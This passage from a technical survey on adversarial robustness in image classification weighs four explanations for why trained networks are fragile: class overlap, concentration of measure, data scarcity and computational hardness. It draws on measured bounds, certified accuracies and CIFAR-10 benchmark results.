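The result for generative tasks relies on cryptographic assumptions. It needs encryption that allows computing on encrypted data with keys tied to identities, short proofs that can be updated after each step of a computation, and problems that parallel computing cannot speed up much. A companion theorem, which counts examples instead of running time, uses signatures and short zero-knowledge proofs. Gluch and colleagues present the results as formal evidence that computation at the time of a query can improve robustness, as Zaremba and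 colleagues observed in language models. But the successful defender in the proof never uses the trained model, so the theorem doesn't describe a trained model reasoning for longer.

### What images would require

Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational limits on the attacker can protect a natural task such as image classification. Their method would require a trusted party to sign every legitimate image before an attacker could alter it. Images usually reach a classifier unsigned, and a signature would not help if the attacker changed the object in front of the camera. The signature would also cover exact bit values, so the classifier would reject a genuine photograph that had been resized or compressed.

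Without signatures, a defender would need a classifier whose errors are hard to find near almost every image, and a reason to believe that they are hard to find. The attack on independent features doesn't rule out such a classifier. But nothing in an ordinary photograph is known to do what the secret key does, and the panda example showed that errors in standard networks can be easy to find.

A defender could instead conjecture that successful attacks are hard to compute, as cryptographers do with factoring. Garg and colleagues point out that such a claim is testable when the learner is efficient and new examples are easy to generate, because anyone with a successful attack can demonstrate it on fresh examples. Cryptographers trust their assumptions largely because many people have tried and failed to refute them. Defences for image classifiers, including the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues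 broke, have a poor record by this standard.

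## Which of these limits explains the fragility of trained networks?

In 2018 Bubeck and colleagues offered four possible explanations for fragility: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. Researchers have since collected enough measurements on image classifiers to test each explanation, though mostly on small images.

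### Are the classes too close together?

The transport bound tests the first explanation directly. Bhagoji and colleagues computed it for two classes from each of three collections: the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST, dresses and trainers from Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), and cats and horses from CIFAR-10. The attacker can change every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to a fixed limit. On CIFAR-10 the bound stays at zero up to a limit of about 0.2, more than six times the usual attack size of 8/255. On the other two collections it is almost always zero below 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

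Dai and colleagues covered all ten classes and the full training sets, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. They give a bound of 0 for CIFAR-10 at radius 2, which also covers the 8/255 attack because that attack moves an image by at most 1.74. By radius 3, there are about three million triples of CIFAR-10 images that the attacker can move to a common point, but counting these triples does not raise the bound above what pairs give. The best deterministic classifier is nearly as good as the best randomised one at small radii, so randomisation helps little on these samples.

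In high dimensions, a bound of zero on a sample is weak evidence about the population. The figures for the digits 1, 4 and 7 show how the bound depends on the sample:

| Radius | 1,000 training images per digit | Full training set, about 6,300 per digit | Test set, 1,000 per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.7% |
| 3.5 | 22.8% | 25.9% | 21.8% |

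Six times as many images raise the bound by about 13% at radius 3.5 but more than double it at radius 2. (Dai and colleagues also give 0 for all ten digits at radius 2. That must be rounded, since these three digits alone force errors on about 0.1% of all images.)

The CIFAR-10 sample is even less informative. The distance from an image to the nearest image of another class averages between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on the class, while a conflict at 8/255 requires a distance below 3.5. If images can vary locally in 20 independent ways, the sample would need tens of millions of times as many images to bring neighbours that close.

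A simple classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image makes no robust errors on the training set if images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart. But when it compares raw pixels, it misclassifies more than half of new CIFAR-10 images, even without an attack.

Certificates give an upper bound on the lowest possible robust error. A classifier's certified error on fresh test images is an upper bound on its robust error on the population, apart from sampling error. The best certified CIFAR-10 classifier that Dai and colleagues found had a certified error of 60% at radius 1 and 80% at radius 2. Together, the two kinds of evidence place the lowest possible robust error at radius 1 somewhere between 0 and 60%.

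Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, look for conditions that guarantee a robust classifier exists. They build on a theorem by Pal and colleagues for balanced classes. A robust classifier can exist only if each class has most of its probability in a region of small volume. One does exist if, in addition, few inputs from any class lie within 2ε of another class's region.

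For Gaussian classes these regions are ellipsoids, and a classifier that picks the nearest ellipsoid has an explicit certified radius. Emmanouilidis and colleagues extend this to images by first passing them through a pretrained encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector. If the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor L near an image, dividing the vector's certified radius by L gives a certified radius for the image.

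They report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that matches or beats earlier methods. Their guarantee for the population requires the vectors to approximately follow a mixture of Gaussians, which is again hard to verify from a sample.

### Do images concentrate?

Even if the classes are far apart, concentration of measure could put most images close to one that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect on images using error-region risk. They searched for an error region of a given size that grows as little as possible when it is expanded to include every input an attacker could move into it. If such a region grows only a little, concentration alone cannot force a high risk on every classifier with that error rate.

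One method estimates the limit for per-pixel attacks by grouping the densest training images into clusters, drawing a box around each cluster and counting everything outside the boxes as an error. With 40 boxes on CIFAR-10, 14.2% of test images were errors, and 29.2% either were errors or could be turned into errors by changing each pixel by up to 8/255. A network adversarially trained by Madry and colleagues had a similar ordinary error, 12.7%, but a robust error of 53.0%. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, the estimated limit was 8.3%, close to the trained network's robust error of 10.7%.

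The finite sample matters less here than for the transport bound. The boxes come from the training images, and 10,000 test images are enough to measure a fixed region's growth to within about one percentage point, although the number of boxes was tuned on the test images, which makes the figure slightly optimistic. The sample cannot show whether some other region grows more slowly. The theorem that the search converges to the true limit requires T⁴ images for T boxes, or about 2.6 million for 40 boxes, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

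Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found a slower-growing region by replacing the boxes with half-spaces. For CIFAR-10 classifiers with an ordinary error of about 5%, this lowered the estimated risk at 8/255 from about 18% to below 7%.

A half-space can grow so little because it may depend on a single pixel. Suppose that this pixel's brightness is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.25, and that a classifier errs exactly on the 5% of images where the pixel is brightest. Changing the other 3,071 values doesn't help an attacker, who can brighten this pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.13 standard deviations. The risk therefore rises only from 5% to 6.4%.

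Prescott and colleagues conclude that the tighter estimates rule out concentration as the reason current classifiers are fragile. The estimates show that concentration alone forces very little fragility. But finding a robust error region is much easier than finding a robust classifier, and nobody would train a classifier that fails only when one pixel is bright.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that labels are essential to understanding these limits, and this is probably the best defence of the first explanation. The concentration estimates allow errors to be anywhere, but real errors presumably fall mostly on images with uncertain labels. A region of such images might grow much faster.

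### Is there too little data?

Adversarially trained networks usually make many more errors under attack on new images than on their training images, as would be expected if they had too little training data. Adding data also helps. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues used a trained network to label 500,000 images, added them to the CIFAR-10 training set, and beat the best earlier robust accuracy by more than five percentage points.

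Synthetic images make this evidence harder to interpret. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues trained image generators on only the original CIFAR-10 training set and used their output as extra training data. Robust accuracy at 8/255 reached 66.1%, about nine points above the previous best. Since the generators were trained only on the original images, those images must have contained the information behind this gain, and earlier training methods had failed to extract it. That favours the fourth explanation over the second.

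Robust overfitting supports the same conclusion. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a 2020 finding by Rice, Wong and Kolter that continued adversarial training can lower the robust loss on the training set while making the network less robust on new images. Stopping earlier recovers the lost accuracy without extra data. A larger sample might also prevent the overfitting, so the finding doesn't show that 50,000 images are enough.

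At larger radii, networks fail even on the images they were trained on, which a shortage of data cannot explain. For cats and horses, Bhagoji and colleagues could not get adversarial training to converge above radius 1.5, although the bound for the whole collection is still 0 at radius 2. Dai and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 images each of aeroplanes, birds and ships. At a radius where the optimum is close to zero, its robust error on those images was never much below 60%, compared with 67% for a constant classifier.

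Dai and colleagues then tried larger networks, which did better at radius 1 but lost most of that advantage at larger radii. They also tried removing the training images that even an optimal classifier cannot handle, but this raised the error on the full training set at radius 3 from 57% to 64%. They suspect either that the networks cannot represent a good enough classifier or that the optimiser fails to find it. The first possibility has some theoretical support, since Hanneke and Shaeiri cite laws under which fitting data smoothly can require extra parameters.

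The second explanation, a shortage of training data, is most convincing at small radii, where networks do fit their training images. It is consistent with the theorems, since robust learning takes far more examples than ordinary learning in the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues, and natural images might resemble that problem.

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues published scaling laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which predict robust accuracy from network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. According to these laws, accuracy grows slowly and levels off near 90%. This extrapolates well beyond the networks they trained, but it suggests that more data of the same kind would give diminishing returns.

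### Could the search be intractable?

Nobody has shown that any of the constructed hard tasks resembles natural images, so the evidence on the third explanation is indirect. In the strongest version of that explanation, efficient learners do hardly better than chance under attack, as in the hidden-direction task. Results on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, count against this version, because the certified classifiers in Dai and colleagues' comparison guaranteed 40% accuracy at radius 1 and 20% at radius 2.

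Fitting the training set robustly is computationally easy, since it is enough to give each input the label of its nearest training example. Any computational obstacle would lie in finding a classifier that is both robust and accurate on new images.

An efficient method with close to the highest possible robust accuracy would refute the third explanation, computational hardness, for the images and attack size it was tested on. Proving that explanation would require an agreed mathematical description of natural images. Measuring how accuracy grows with computing time would also help test it. In the hidden-direction task, a learner should stay near chance until it has enormous resources, whereas robust accuracy on images has risen gradually.

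The best defence of the third explanation is that gradual progress is compatible with a milder kind of hardness. In agnostic learning of halfspaces, the running time grows steeply as the permitted excess error shrinks. If classifying images were similar, learners would easily get well above chance, but each further point of accuracy would take far more computation than the last. However, a poor training method could also make accuracy rise slowly, so we can't tell the third explanation from the fourth by the shape of the curve.

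### How far have better methods come?

Published results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 support the fourth explanation. Madry and colleagues' network was 47% accurate under attack in 2018. The best published figure rose to 66% in 2021 with Gowal and colleagues' synthetic images, to 71% in 2023 when Wang and colleagues used a better image generator, and to 74% in 2024 with Bartoldson and colleagues' networks. Smaller design choices matter too. Hanneke and Shaeiri mention that under adversarial training, smooth activation functions can outperform ReLU, the widely used function that sets negative values to zero.

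RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In mid-2024, Amini and colleagues reported 75.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.1% on ImageNet at 4/255, the highest up to then. Their method removes small variations from the features inside a trained network. This might also make the gradients less useful to an attacker, so an attack designed for the method could succeed more often than AutoAttack. Like all accuracies measured with particular attacks, these are upper limits on the true robust accuracy.

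In a small test, Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that human accuracy under this attack would be about 90%, short of 100% because some of the perturbed images no longer matched their original labels. Part of the robust error at 8/255 may therefore be unavoidable when the original label counts as correct. The transport bound of zero does not reflect this error because the bound is positive only when the sample contains two images of different classes that are close enough together.

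The attacks in that test targeted a network, so the 15-point gap between the best network and people cannot simply be attributed to poor algorithms. Nobody can compute the perturbation that would mislead a person most, and a person's robust error, as defined, could be well above 10%. However, people can still recognise many of the attacked images on which the network fails, so those images still contain the information needed to classify them.

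The predicted ceiling of 90% likewise applies only to adversarial training with synthetic data as researchers practised it in 2024. Another method could follow a different curve, just as early stopping and synthetic images changed what a network could learn from the same 50,000 photographs.
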